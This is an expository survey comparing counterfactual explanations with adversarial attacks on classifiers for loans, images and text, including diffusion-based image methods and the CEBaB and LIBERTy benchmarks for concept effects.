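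Both methods also measure distance between the short lists rather than between the applications, so "closest" means closest in the latent space. Two applications can be close there and still differ a good deal in salary. How much they can differ depends on the decoder's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the two searches stop at radii r₁ and r₂, their outputs are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This only means that both searches stay near the same starting point. One could still have moved towards more salary and the other towards more savings.

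An autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, so the decoded application may differ from the original before the search has changed anything. An explanation that compares the original with the final output would include these differences, even though they may be unrelated to the decision.

### How similar explanations and attacks turn out

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the two kinds of search mathematically and on data. For the mathematical comparison, they assume that the score is linear near the input. With Euclidean distance and a target score of 0, the method of Wachter and colleagues then approaches the point DeepFool finds as λ goes to 0. The Carlini-Wagner attack finds the same point if c is m/|w|². In the loan example, c is 0.2 and all three methods lead to (1.6, 1.8).

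The result here depends largely on the choice of Euclidean distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend the Manhattan distance, with which their method would return (1, 2.25) for the same applicant, while DeepFool would still return (1.6, 1.8). Pawelczyk and colleagues say that they use one distance throughout to make the comparison fair, and that the rescaling by median absolute deviation fits into their proof. The rescaling does fit, but the preference for few changes comes from adding up absolute changes instead of squares. The proof therefore shows that the methods coincide when they share a distance, but not how often they coincide as people actually use them.

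When λ isn't close to 0, the theorems give upper limits on how far apart the outputs can be. These limits shrink as the original score approaches the target, so applicants who narrowly missed a loan should get nearly the same answer from either kind of method. But the limits can be very loose. In the loan example with λ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the two outputs are 0.004 apart, while the limit from the theorem for the Carlini-Wagner attack is 249, even though the whole distance to the boundary is 1. As λ goes to 0, the outputs converge but the limit grows without bound. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that no result on their data violated a limit, but a correct theorem guarantees this for a linear model.

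The experiments are more informative. They used three collections of records: Adult (48,842 people, with the task of predicting an income above $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants released on bail) and German Credit (1,000 applications). On each, the group trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They then ran both kinds of search to turn unfavourable decisions into favourable ones. For each person they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the range of the averages when an explanation method and an attack belong to the same family (both follow gradients, or both search a latent space) and when they don't:

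| Records | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Adult | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| German Credit | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

On these records, an explanation method had more in common with an attack from its own family than with one from the other family, so technique predicted the result better than purpose did. The highest figures should be discounted somewhat, because the group gave C-CHVAE and the latent attack the same autoencoder, and their searches are already nearly identical. The group also let every method change every feature, including those a person can't act on. This made the comparison even, but it removed one of the few things that distinguish an explanation for a loan applicant from an attack. Rank correlation also ignores size, so changes of (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) would agree perfectly. The group therefore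 also counted how often two outputs nearly coincided. The gradient method matched the two gradient attacks more closely than it matched the latent one, which is consistent with the theory.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. They can't tell from their results, because they never checked the true labels of the changed records, which are needed to identify adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense. Suppose both searches give a person in the Adult records more education and longer working hours, and the classifier now predicts an income above $50,000. If people with such records do earn that much, the prediction is right, and the attack has failed to produce an adversarial example. The models for German Credit were right only 71% and 72% of the time, so some of the original decisions will also have been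 wrong, and some of the flips may have corrected them.

### How hard it is to find the closest one

All of these searches return an input that flips the decision, but none guarantees that it is the closest one. For a linear score, the formula gives the closest input. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) finds that the exact problem is hard for most other classifiers. The paper collects results on how hard it is to decide whether any change within a given limit produces the desired decision. For a single linear classifier or a decision tree, an algorithm can decide this in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For a neural network of the common ReLU type, the question is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large group of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most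 computer scientists believe that none exists.

Small changes to the problem can determine whether it is easy or hard. Finding a counterfactual is easy for a single linear classifier but hard for several that vote together. It also becomes hard for a single linear classifier if the counterfactual has to be plausible and a neural network judges plausibility. For classifiers that copy the label of the most similar known cases, the problem with numerical features is easy under Euclidean distance but hard under Manhattan distance, which is the one that gives short explanations.

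Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly best answer is intractable in the worst case. Their result concerns yes-or-no features and a weighted sum of the gap and the size of the change. If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, as is commonly believed, then no fast algorithm can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and also for sums of decision trees. The proofs build on a standard logic puzzle. Roughly, one can construct a network that gives the requested output only for inputs that solve the puzzle, so a search that always came close to the smallest sum would also solve the puzzle. When a search does badly, it may therefore miss the requested output entirely, not just recommend too large a change.

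These results describe worst cases, and a bank's model is unlikely to contain a logic puzzle. They also mostly assume features with a few separate values, such as yes or no. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored, and say it is still unclear how close to optimal the explanations from many gradient methods are. They suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of seeking the best one, and note that searches that stop in a local minimum often still produce useful explanations.

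Suppose a bank gives a rejected loan applicant the usual explanation, that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more and that nothing less would have been enough. The bank can check the first claim by running the model once. To check the second, it needs either a model simple enough for an exact search or a proof, which most searches don't provide.

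## Image counterfactuals that a person can recognise

A search for the smallest change to a photograph that flips the classifier's label tends to return an image that looks the same as the original. To get visible changes, researchers either retrain the classifier until invisible changes no longer flip its label, or keep the classifier and use a generative model to restrict the search. Both methods make the result easier to interpret, but it then depends partly on the retraining or the generative model, and it is hard to tell how much.

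### Retraining the classifier

In adversarial training, developers attack each training image throughout training, and the network learns to give the attacked version its true label. The linear score from the previous section shows how this can change the gradient. There, shifting every value by one grey level moved the score by 5.9. If training reduces all but 1,000 of the 150,528 slopes to zero, the same attack moves the score by only 0.04. The closest change that raises the score by 5 then moves each of the other 1,000 values by half the range from black to full brightness, which anyone would notice.

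This arithmetic doesn't require the 1,000 values to lie on an animal's coat rather than be scattered over the picture, but in practice they do seem to follow visible features. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier papers that obtained meaningful changes from classifiers trained this way, called robust classifiers, just by raising the score of the target class.

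Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered training images so that an ordinary network put each one in a chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the invisible patterns added to the images must carry real information about the classes. The group calls these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class but a tiny change can reverse them. Adversarial training makes them unreliable, so the network has to rely on features that still predict the class under attack.

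Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later qualified this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that the same patterns are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. So the patterns may depend on training with labels as much as on the photographs.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an invisible change to an image can accurately show why an ordinary classifier made its decision, and it fails as an explanation only because nobody can interpret it. Robust training produces a different classifier that doesn't rely on the patterns these changes alter, so its counterfactuals can't show whether the original classifier used them. Robust training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) consider this a particular problem in medicine.

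### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie keep the classifier as it is and put a diffusion model in front of it during the search. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, a program buries real images in noise step by step, and a network learns to undo each step. The noisy version of an image x₀ at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

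where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. To produce a new image, one starts from pure noise and denoises all the way back. Their method, ACE (for "adversarial counterfactual explanations"), uses only the last few steps. For a photograph of a serious face that should become a smiling one, it works as follows:

1. Make a copy x′ of the photograph.
2. Add noise to the copy up to step 5 of 50, and let the diffusion model remove it again. The result is the filtered copy F(x′).
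3. Give the filtered copy to the classifier and measure how far it is from "smiling". Add a penalty for the distance between the copy and the original.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and change the copy a little in the direction that lowers the sum. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times.
5. Mark the regions where the result clearly differs from the original. This gives a mask, perhaps around the mouth.
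6. Add noise once more and denoise, but at each step replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the original.

Steps 1 to 4 minimise L(F(x′), y′) + λ·d(x′, x), where y′ is the target class and L measures how far the classifier is from choosing it. This is the usual sum of a gap and a distance, except that the classifier only receives the filtered copy. The added noise destroys an invisible pattern and the diffusion model doesn't restore it, so adding one doesn't help the attack. Denoising can also change a person's hairstyle when the search is only meant to add a smile, so steps 5 and 6 use a mask to restore the original hair.

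On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, ACE flipped a smile classifier's decision for 99.9% of the faces. ImageNet, which contains many kinds of object, was harder, with flip rates ranging from 47% between zebras and sorrel horses to 97% between Egyptian and Persian cats, depending partly on the distance. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the classifier also uses an object's surroundings, which makes some target classes unreasonable to ask for.

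They describe the filter as making the classifier robust without changing its weights. One could equally say that the search explains a new classifier, made up of the diffusion model followed by the original one. The finished image does change the original classifier's decision, so it is a counterfactual for that classifier too. But the filter is designed to remove non-robust features, and if the original classifier normally relies on them, the explanation omits some of what determines its decisions.

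### What the other diffusion methods change

The same three researchers had earlier proposed DiME, which steers the diffusion model itself, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022). DiME adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200 and then denoises it one step at a time, nudging each step towards the target class. Ordinary classifiers work poorly on noisy images, and when the researchers applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, only 19.7% of the decisions flipped. DiME therefore runs the diffusion model to the end at every step, computes the gradient on the resulting clean image, and goes back to the noisy one. This raised the flip rate to 97.9%, but one explanation takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion network, against about 500 for ACE.

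FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), replaces the long inner run with an estimate of the clean image that takes less compute, and adds a mask. *MaskDiME* (2026) extends this approach with two masks guided by the classifier's gradients to keep the change local.

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, also estimates the clean image in one step, by predicting the noise in x_t, subtracting it and rescaling. DVCE starts halfway along the noising process and fixes the relative strengths of the classifier and the distance, so that the same settings work for different images. But a diffusion model doesn't guarantee a visible change by itself. When Augustin and colleagues guided the model with an ordinary classifier, the images hardly changed. In one example, the classifier was 99% confident that a barely altered ladybird was a weevil.

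To fix this, they added a robust classifier to help guide the changes. At each step, the program computes the gradients of both classifiers. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30° from that of the classifier under study, the program uses the nearest direction that is within 30°. This step still raises the score of the classifier under study, at 87% of the steepest possible rate (the cosine of 30°). With this correction, the changes became visible.

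*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) objects that when the two classifiers' gradients differ strongly, the robust classifier produces most of the explanation. This may well be right about what a person sees, because the original classifier's gradient alone produced almost no visible change until the robust classifier was added. But it overstates the robust classifier's effect on the direction of the step, which stays closer to the original classifier's gradient.

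*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Even among realistic images, a classifier's score can have small, accidental dips, and a search for the nearest image that flips the prediction may stop at one. The paper's method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a copy of the classifier whose score varies more smoothly. It then follows the copy's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model, until the original classifier's prediction flips. SCE also applies the mask at every step instead of only at the end. After finding a counterfactual, it blocks the changes already used and searches again. For an image of a blond person, one search darkened the hair and another altered features that distinguish men from women, which suggests that the classifier used both.

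### Moving through a latent space

Diffusion models are not the only way to keep a search among realistic images. The latent-space search for loan applications has a counterpart for pictures. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encode an image as a short list of numbers z and repeat the update

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

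until the score reaches its target. Here G decodes the list into an image and η is the size of each step. They call the method Counterfactual Attacks. It has no distance penalty, and relies on starting at the original and stopping as soon as the score is high enough.

In one of their examples, a digit classifier misread a six as a zero. Moving the image's code towards "six" lengthened the stroke at the upper left until the classifier read the digit as a six. An engineer can name this correction, which is usually not true of the smallest pixel change that would fix the error.

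Goldwasser and Hooker also quantify each change when the dataset comes with descriptors such as "wears glasses" or "smiling". They train a predictor for each descriptor and subtract its output on the original from its output on the counterfactual. They then average these differences over many images, reversing the sign for searches that lower the score. The averages summarise what tends to push the classifier in each direction, so nobody has to inspect hundreds of pairs. But the differences measure what changed in the pictures, and a descriptor could change without influencing the classifier, for example because the decoder tends to draw glasses on older faces. They did not benchmark the images widely against other methods because they wanted a method that was easy to implement.

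Mirror-CFE, from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, uses the classifier's own embedding as the latent space. In the last layer the boundary between two classes is flat, so the program can compute the nearest point on it exactly. It treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the embedding z along a straight line towards its reflection:

z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) · w/|w|²

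Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights, b is the difference between their offsets, and k runs from 0 to 1. (The paper's formula has |w| where |w|² belongs, which is correct only if |w| is 1.) For example, the refused applicant with the score 3a + 4b − 12 starts at (1, 1) and reaches the boundary at (1.6, 1.8) when k is 0.5. When k is 1, she is at (2.2, 2.6), and her score has changed from −5 to 5. For images, the points on this line are embeddings, and a decoder turns each into a picture, so a person can watch a four become a nine.

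The decoder is still a generative network that needs training. When Chowdhury and colleagues simply rewarded it for staying close to the original picture, it learned to add invisible noise that flipped the classifier's prediction. A generator can thus produce adversarial examples itself if that is the easiest way to meet its training objective. Chowdhury and colleagues now require the generated picture's distance to the original, divided by its distance to real images of the target class, to roughly match the same ratio in the embedding.

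### What the usual measures reward

Researchers compare these methods with a handful of measures, each of which a poor explanation can satisfy:

| Measure | What researchers compute | A poor explanation that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of attempts that reach the target decision | An ordinary invisible attack |
| Realism | How much the set of altered images resembles a set of real ones | A photograph with almost nothing changed |
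| Closeness | The distance from the original, in pixels or in a network's embedding | An ordinary invisible attack |
| Sparsity | How few nameable attributes change | A changed smile, when the classifier also relies on the cheeks |
| Diversity | How much several counterfactuals for one image differ | The same smile in front of different backgrounds |

The common measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the embeddings that a standard network gives them, with lower values being better. A counterfactual keeps most of the original image's pixels, so comparing altered images with their originals gives a good score to any method that changes little. In the ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues therefore split the dataset, alter one part and compare it with the other. This reversed one of their own results. On an age classifier for high-resolution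 faces, the version of ACE that uses Euclidean distance had a lower FID than DiME on the ordinary measure (16.4 against 18.7) but a higher one on the corrected measure (28.2 against 27.8).

Human judgement of realism has a similar weakness. In a study with 20 people, Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with two older methods. Participants judged 52% of the images from Blended Diffusion, an image editor, to be realistic, against 35% for DVCE, although the editor's images often had little in common with the originals. DVCE scored higher for meaningful changes, at 62% against 39%. All three methods explained a robust classifier, so the study didn't test the 30° correction that DVCE needs for ordinary classifiers.

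Measures that average only over successful flips can also make a method that fails on difficult images look better than it is. An older method, DiVE, kept 97% of faces recognisable as the same person while flipping 45% of the smile decisions. When the DiME researchers ran it for longer, its flip rate rose to 92% and the share of recognisable faces fell to 73%. An even clearer case comes from Bender and colleagues, who score sparsity as 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the lesser attributes to the largest change. With smoothing switched off, SCE had a perfect sparsity score on a synthetic task, although it flipped only 2% of the decisions.

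Sparsity is also a doubtful goal for anyone looking for spurious correlations. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues imagine one method that reveals every attribute a smile classifier depends on and another that can edit only the mouth. The second gets the better score because it changes fewer attributes. They propose instead to compare each attribute's correlation with smiling in the dataset's labels to the correlation between changes in that attribute and changes in smiling in the counterfactuals, and to add up the differences. On this measure DiME and DiVE are almost equal, at 2.30 and 2.36, although DiME changes clearly fewer attributes. But because the measure uses the correlations in the data as its reference, a method can match them perfectly even if the classifier ignores half of the attributes involved.

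DiME's images for one face are about twice as diverse as ACE's, partly because DiME changes regions, such as the background, that should have stayed the same.

### Whether the visible change comes from the classifier

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that these methods explain one black box with another. A generative model trained on faces has learned that cheeks rise when people smile. If a search pushes it towards a smile, it may raise the cheeks even if the classifier doesn't use them, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on cheeks. The explanation will also miss a real weakness if the classifier reacts to a fine texture that the generative model smooths away.

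An experiment in the ACE paper shows that the generative model can affect the result in this way. Jeanneret and colleagues passed the images from the attack stage through the diffusion model once more, without using the classifier. The number of changed attributes barely moved, from 3.48 to 3.43, but the difference from the correlations in the data fell from 3.05 to 1.68. They conclude that the generative model captures how attributes depend on each other. The attack had used the same kind of filter throughout, so the filtered image is closer to what the classifier received during the search. Even so, a step that added no information from the classifier improved the score on a measure meant to show whether a method reveals the classifier's correlations.

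Those who use diffusion models can reply that their models were trained without class labels, so the push towards "smiling" must come from the classifier. In a control experiment with DiME, adding noise to a face and removing it flipped 97.9% of decisions with guidance from the classifier but only 8.6% without it, so the classifier accounts for most of the flips. The control doesn't show which parts of the altered face the classifier needed for its new decision, though, since a push towards a smile can also change the cheeks.

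The reply is weaker for DVCE, because its robust classifier did learn from labels. Augustin and colleagues generated explanations for three ordinary classifiers and noticed that the explanations for all three seemed to change roofs and towers when the target was a church or a stupa. They took this as a sign of which features are important to the classifiers' decisions. However, all the explanations used the same diffusion model and robust classifier, either of which could have produced the towers. Their comparison of three robust classifiers is better evidence, since each guided the diffusion model without a second classifier. The images differed between classifiers, so the diffusion model alone didn't determine them.

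A stronger test is to plant a fault in the classifier and see whether the explanation finds it. Bender and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which an irrelevant feature went together with the class. In one dataset, a copyright tag tended to appear on smiling faces. In another, the brightness of a small square determined the class, but the brightness of the background varied with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. In the third, the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another. The table gives each method's flip rate, followed by the share of those flips that also worked on a newly trained copy of the classifier, both in per cent:

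| Planted feature | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Background brightness | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
| Hospital | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

Most flips by DiME and FastDiME on the first two datasets worked only on the classifier used in the search. These images behaved like adversarial examples even though they had been through a diffusion model. Bender and colleagues say that SCE had the highest share of flips that also worked on a retrained classifier in five of their six comparisons. By their own numbers it was four, although ACE's perfect result on the background task rests on very few flips. The test also suits SCE, which searches on one retrained copy of the classifier and has another judge the result. An image that flips only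 the original classifier still shows how that classifier behaves, and an attacker could use it.

The background task gives a more direct answer because the researchers know what the classifier relies on. They divided how often the counterfactuals changed the background by how often the background was the dominant feature, and got 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. Retraining on SCE's images also removed 93% of the classifier's errors, against 9% for the next best method. So a diffusion model can hide a fault completely, but a better search with the same kind of model can reveal it. The diffusion model also helps SCE, since removing it lowered the flip rate to 48.5% and the share that worked on the copy to 41.4%. This is good evidence, but it covers only one large, simple fault, and on the hospital data SCE and FastDiME changed the dominant feature about equally often.

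Some methods deliberately avoid changing spurious features, which can hide a classifier's reliance on them. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a network to split the classifier's embedding into factors that cause the label and factors that are spurious. They then run an attack like ACE's, with a penalty on changes to the spurious factors. They accept that the classifier may use these factors, but consider changes to them uninformative. In their example, a driving system decides between "stop" and "go", and changing what a traffic sign shows tells people more than changing its shape. That may be true for a passenger, but an engineer would want to know if the system relies on the sign's shape, and the penalty makes the search less likely to reveal this.

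Kelly and colleagues produce counterfactuals without a generative model. For a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as showing a tumour. It then looks up a minimal set of pixels from the tumour scan that was enough for that label when all the other pixels were blacked out. In a stricter version, removing those pixels must also change the label. The program places a small rectangle on the original scan and moves the values inside it step by step towards the values in that set. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

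With the more demanding version, Kelly and colleagues flipped the classifier's decision on 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping visible differences within a limit that the generative methods rarely met. They flipped 67% of 277 skin-lesion images, though methods that altered the picture more had higher flip rates when the limit was looser. The comparison favours the program because it mostly rewards closeness to the original image, which the program enforces directly. The edits are also less informative than the phrase "causal explanations" suggests. The program copies the brightness values of the tumour pixels but not their arrangement, so a flip may show only that a patch of a certain brightness is enough to change the decision. Kelly and colleagues would count that as a success, because they want to audit the classifier and don't require the patch to look like disease. They haven't yet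 tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

Their comparison contains one sign of a generator imposing its own pattern. Images from a generative adversarial network, an older type of generative model, were far more similar to each other than the original scans were. The network had apparently learned one alteration that worked and applied it to every scan, although Kelly and colleagues note that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed to this.

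The simplest way to rule out the generative model's influence is to make the change in real life and photograph it. After looking through ACE's counterfactuals, Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that frowning made their age classifier output "old". They photographed one person before and during a frown, in the same surroundings, and the classification changed from young to old. They also found that the smile classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and that red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. A couple of photographs can't show how often these errors occur, but no diffusion model altered them, so in these cases the classifiers did respond to the frown and the cheeks.

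## Counterfactuals for text classifiers and language models

A search on text has to delete, insert or swap whole words, whereas a search on images can darken a pixel by one grey level. A network gives each word an embedding, so gradients exist, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Readers can see every swapped word, so an attack on text can't rely on being invisible. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a review, while changing one pixel doesn't alter which digit an image shows.

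Suppose a classifier for film reviews adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero. It has learned weights of −2 for "dull", +2 for "gripping" and +1 for "beautiful" from its training reviews. Words that rarely appeared in those reviews have a weight of 0.

| Review | Score | Decision | A reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film with beautiful music | −1 | negative | negative |
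| A gripping film with beautiful music | 3 | positive | positive |
| A soporific film with beautiful music | 1 | positive | negative |
| A film with beautiful music | 1 | positive | unclear |

The last three reviews each differ from the original by one word, and all three flip the decision. The "gripping" review is a true counterfactual, and the "soporific" one, which is still negative to a reader, is an adversarial example. Deleting "dull" leaves a review with no settled label. The number of changed words is the same for all three edits, so methods for text need another way to control how an edit changes the meaning.

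### Word swaps and trained editors

TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is designed to replace words while keeping the text's meaning fixed. (BERT is a language network on which many text classifiers of the time were built.) The attack needs only the classifier's outputs. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), it takes candidates for each word from the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, must be at least 0.5 between the old and new word and at least 0.878 between the old and new sentence. The new word must also be the same part of speech, according to *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), and the search is greedy, choosing one swap at a time instead of comparing all combinations.

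Ordinary word embeddings are poorly suited to finding synonyms, because words with opposite meanings, such as "dull" and "gripping", occur in similar sentences and so can have similar embeddings. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that their developers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. In the TextFooler paper's human studies, people found the altered texts legible, grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. That makes an unchanged label likely but doesn't guarantee it, since "a great film" and "a fine film" are also similar in meaning and may deserve different ratings. Another attack, BERT-Attack, takes 48 candidates from BERT. Words that fit a sentence don't necessarily preserve its meaning, so this attack depends more on its other constraints.

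*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) explains a classifier's decisions with edits that are meant to change the text's meaning. It defines a contrastive edit as any change to a text that moves the classifier's decision to a chosen class. MiCE first hides the parts of a text that matter most to the decision, as measured by the classifier's gradients. It trains a second network, the editor, to fill the gaps given the label, so the editor learns which words go with labels such as "positive" and "negative". MiCE then gives the editor the chosen class as the label to produce the contrastive edit.

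The "soporific" review would also qualify as a contrastive edit, but the editor is more likely to use a word like "gripping", because positive reviews contain such words. Like a generative model for images, the editor may therefore hide an odd weakness in the classifier.

### Checking edits that language models write

Researchers can now ask a large language model to rewrite a text so that its label changes. *iFlip* (2026) uses a typical set of checks on the result: the flip rate, the similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, and perplexity. Perplexity serves as a measure of fluency and is low when a language model, here the older GPT-2, assigns the words of a text a high probability. Rare words raise it even in a correct sentence, so "soporific" would probably score worse than "gripping". None of the three checks establishes the rewritten text's true label.

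*DISCO* (2022) had annotators label pairs of sentences after a language model had edited them, choosing whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It measured how often the new label was the intended one and how often it merely differed from the old one. These can differ because an edit meant to create a contradiction may only remove the original implication, which changes the label but not to the intended one.

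Using another language model to check the label is cheaper but unreliable. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models write counterfactuals for news topics, film reviews and sentence pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen models judged whether the true label had changed, and 90 people labelled 45 edits for each combination of writer, method and dataset. Even the best judge differed from the people by 22.78 percentage points on average. Judges agreed with people most often when they came from a different model family than the writer and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with such training were worse at checking the counterfactuals, although they were better at the original task.

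People found that every edited sentence pair had a new label, while the judges found fewer changes. On film reviews, the judges mostly found more changes than people did. In the worst case, Llama3-70B judged that about 86% of its own edits had changed the sentiment, while people put the figure at 42%. (The paper says it subtracts the people's rate from the judge's, but that would put some judges above 100%, so the subtraction must go the other way.) The people didn't always agree with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

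### Measuring the effect of food or service on a rating

Swapping a word shows how a classifier responds to that word, but not how it responds to a concept such as bad food, which people can describe in many ways. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark for measuring the effects of concepts. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one of four concepts changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. An editor might have to turn good food into bad food, or remove any sign of what the food was like, while keeping everything else the same. Five people then checked each concept in each text, and five gave the whole text one to five stars. The benchmark contains 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the concept had the intended value.

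To find the effect of a concept on one decision, one runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts:

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

where N is the list of five probabilities, one per star rating. Suppose the original gets (0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the version with bad food gets (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0). The effect is (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.6, −0.2), so the probability has moved mainly from four stars to two. Averaging over many pairs gives the concept's general effect. The same subtraction on the stars that people gave shows how much the concept affects human ratings. For a change from negative to positive, the averages in stars were:

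| Concept | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on a BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But the classifier responds about 45% more strongly to service than people do, a difference that could matter to a restaurant with slow waiters and wouldn't show up in an accuracy figure alone.

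The benchmark then tests whether explanation methods can estimate these effects without seeing the edited reviews. The error is the distance between the estimated and the actual effect, measured by direction only, by size only, or by both together (the Euclidean distance). These are the errors for the BERT classifier with five ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
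|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | Finds another real review with the desired concept values | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs with and without the concept value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from concept values to outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
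| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the decision among concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the network to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the embedding | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Matching, which finds a similar review, was meant as a simple baseline. Abraham and colleagues call it the best method for both direction and size, but in their detailed results INLP is slightly ahead on direction and S-Learner has the lowest combined error. Their broader conclusion that most of the elaborate methods failed to beat matching still holds.

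The comparison was uneven, however. Matching and S-Learner were given the direction of the concept change and used predicted values for all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither. TCAV's estimate for food is the same whether the food gets better or worse, so it can hardly have the right direction in both cases. Its score of 1.00 may therefore reflect the test's requirements as much as a fault in concept vectors.

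The human edits are also an imperfect standard. Abraham and colleagues had 176 pairs in which two people edited the same review towards the same goal, and most of the resulting ratings differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is modest noise for a classifier, but it is as large as the average effect of service. Changing a concept while keeping the text natural often meant rewriting most of it, as the share of a text that editors changed clustered around 28% and 77%.

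### What a newer benchmark found

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced human editors with an explicit model of how each text comes about, and produced synthetic CVs, medical self-reports and interviews with nurses. In the CV data, for example, equations determine how a person's gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect the quality of the application. A program samples the values, and the language model GPT-4o writes the text from them, following a fixed template and persona. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

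Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. The best method was a form of matching that uses a network trained on the same task to find similar texts. Its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals written by a language model. They also measured how often each method correctly ranked two concept changes by the size of their effect. Matching was correct 74% of the time and the written counterfactuals 49%, which is about the same as guessing.

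Earlier research on CEBaB had found instead that written counterfactuals did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human edits are the standard. The two benchmarks also define counterfactuals differently. CEBaB's editors held the other concepts constant, whereas in the CV data a change of gender may also change the applicant's education. Gender affects the quality label in the CV data only through such intermediate concepts. Testing whether a model would treat the same CV differently under a woman's name requires an edit that holds the other concepts constant, as in CEBaB.

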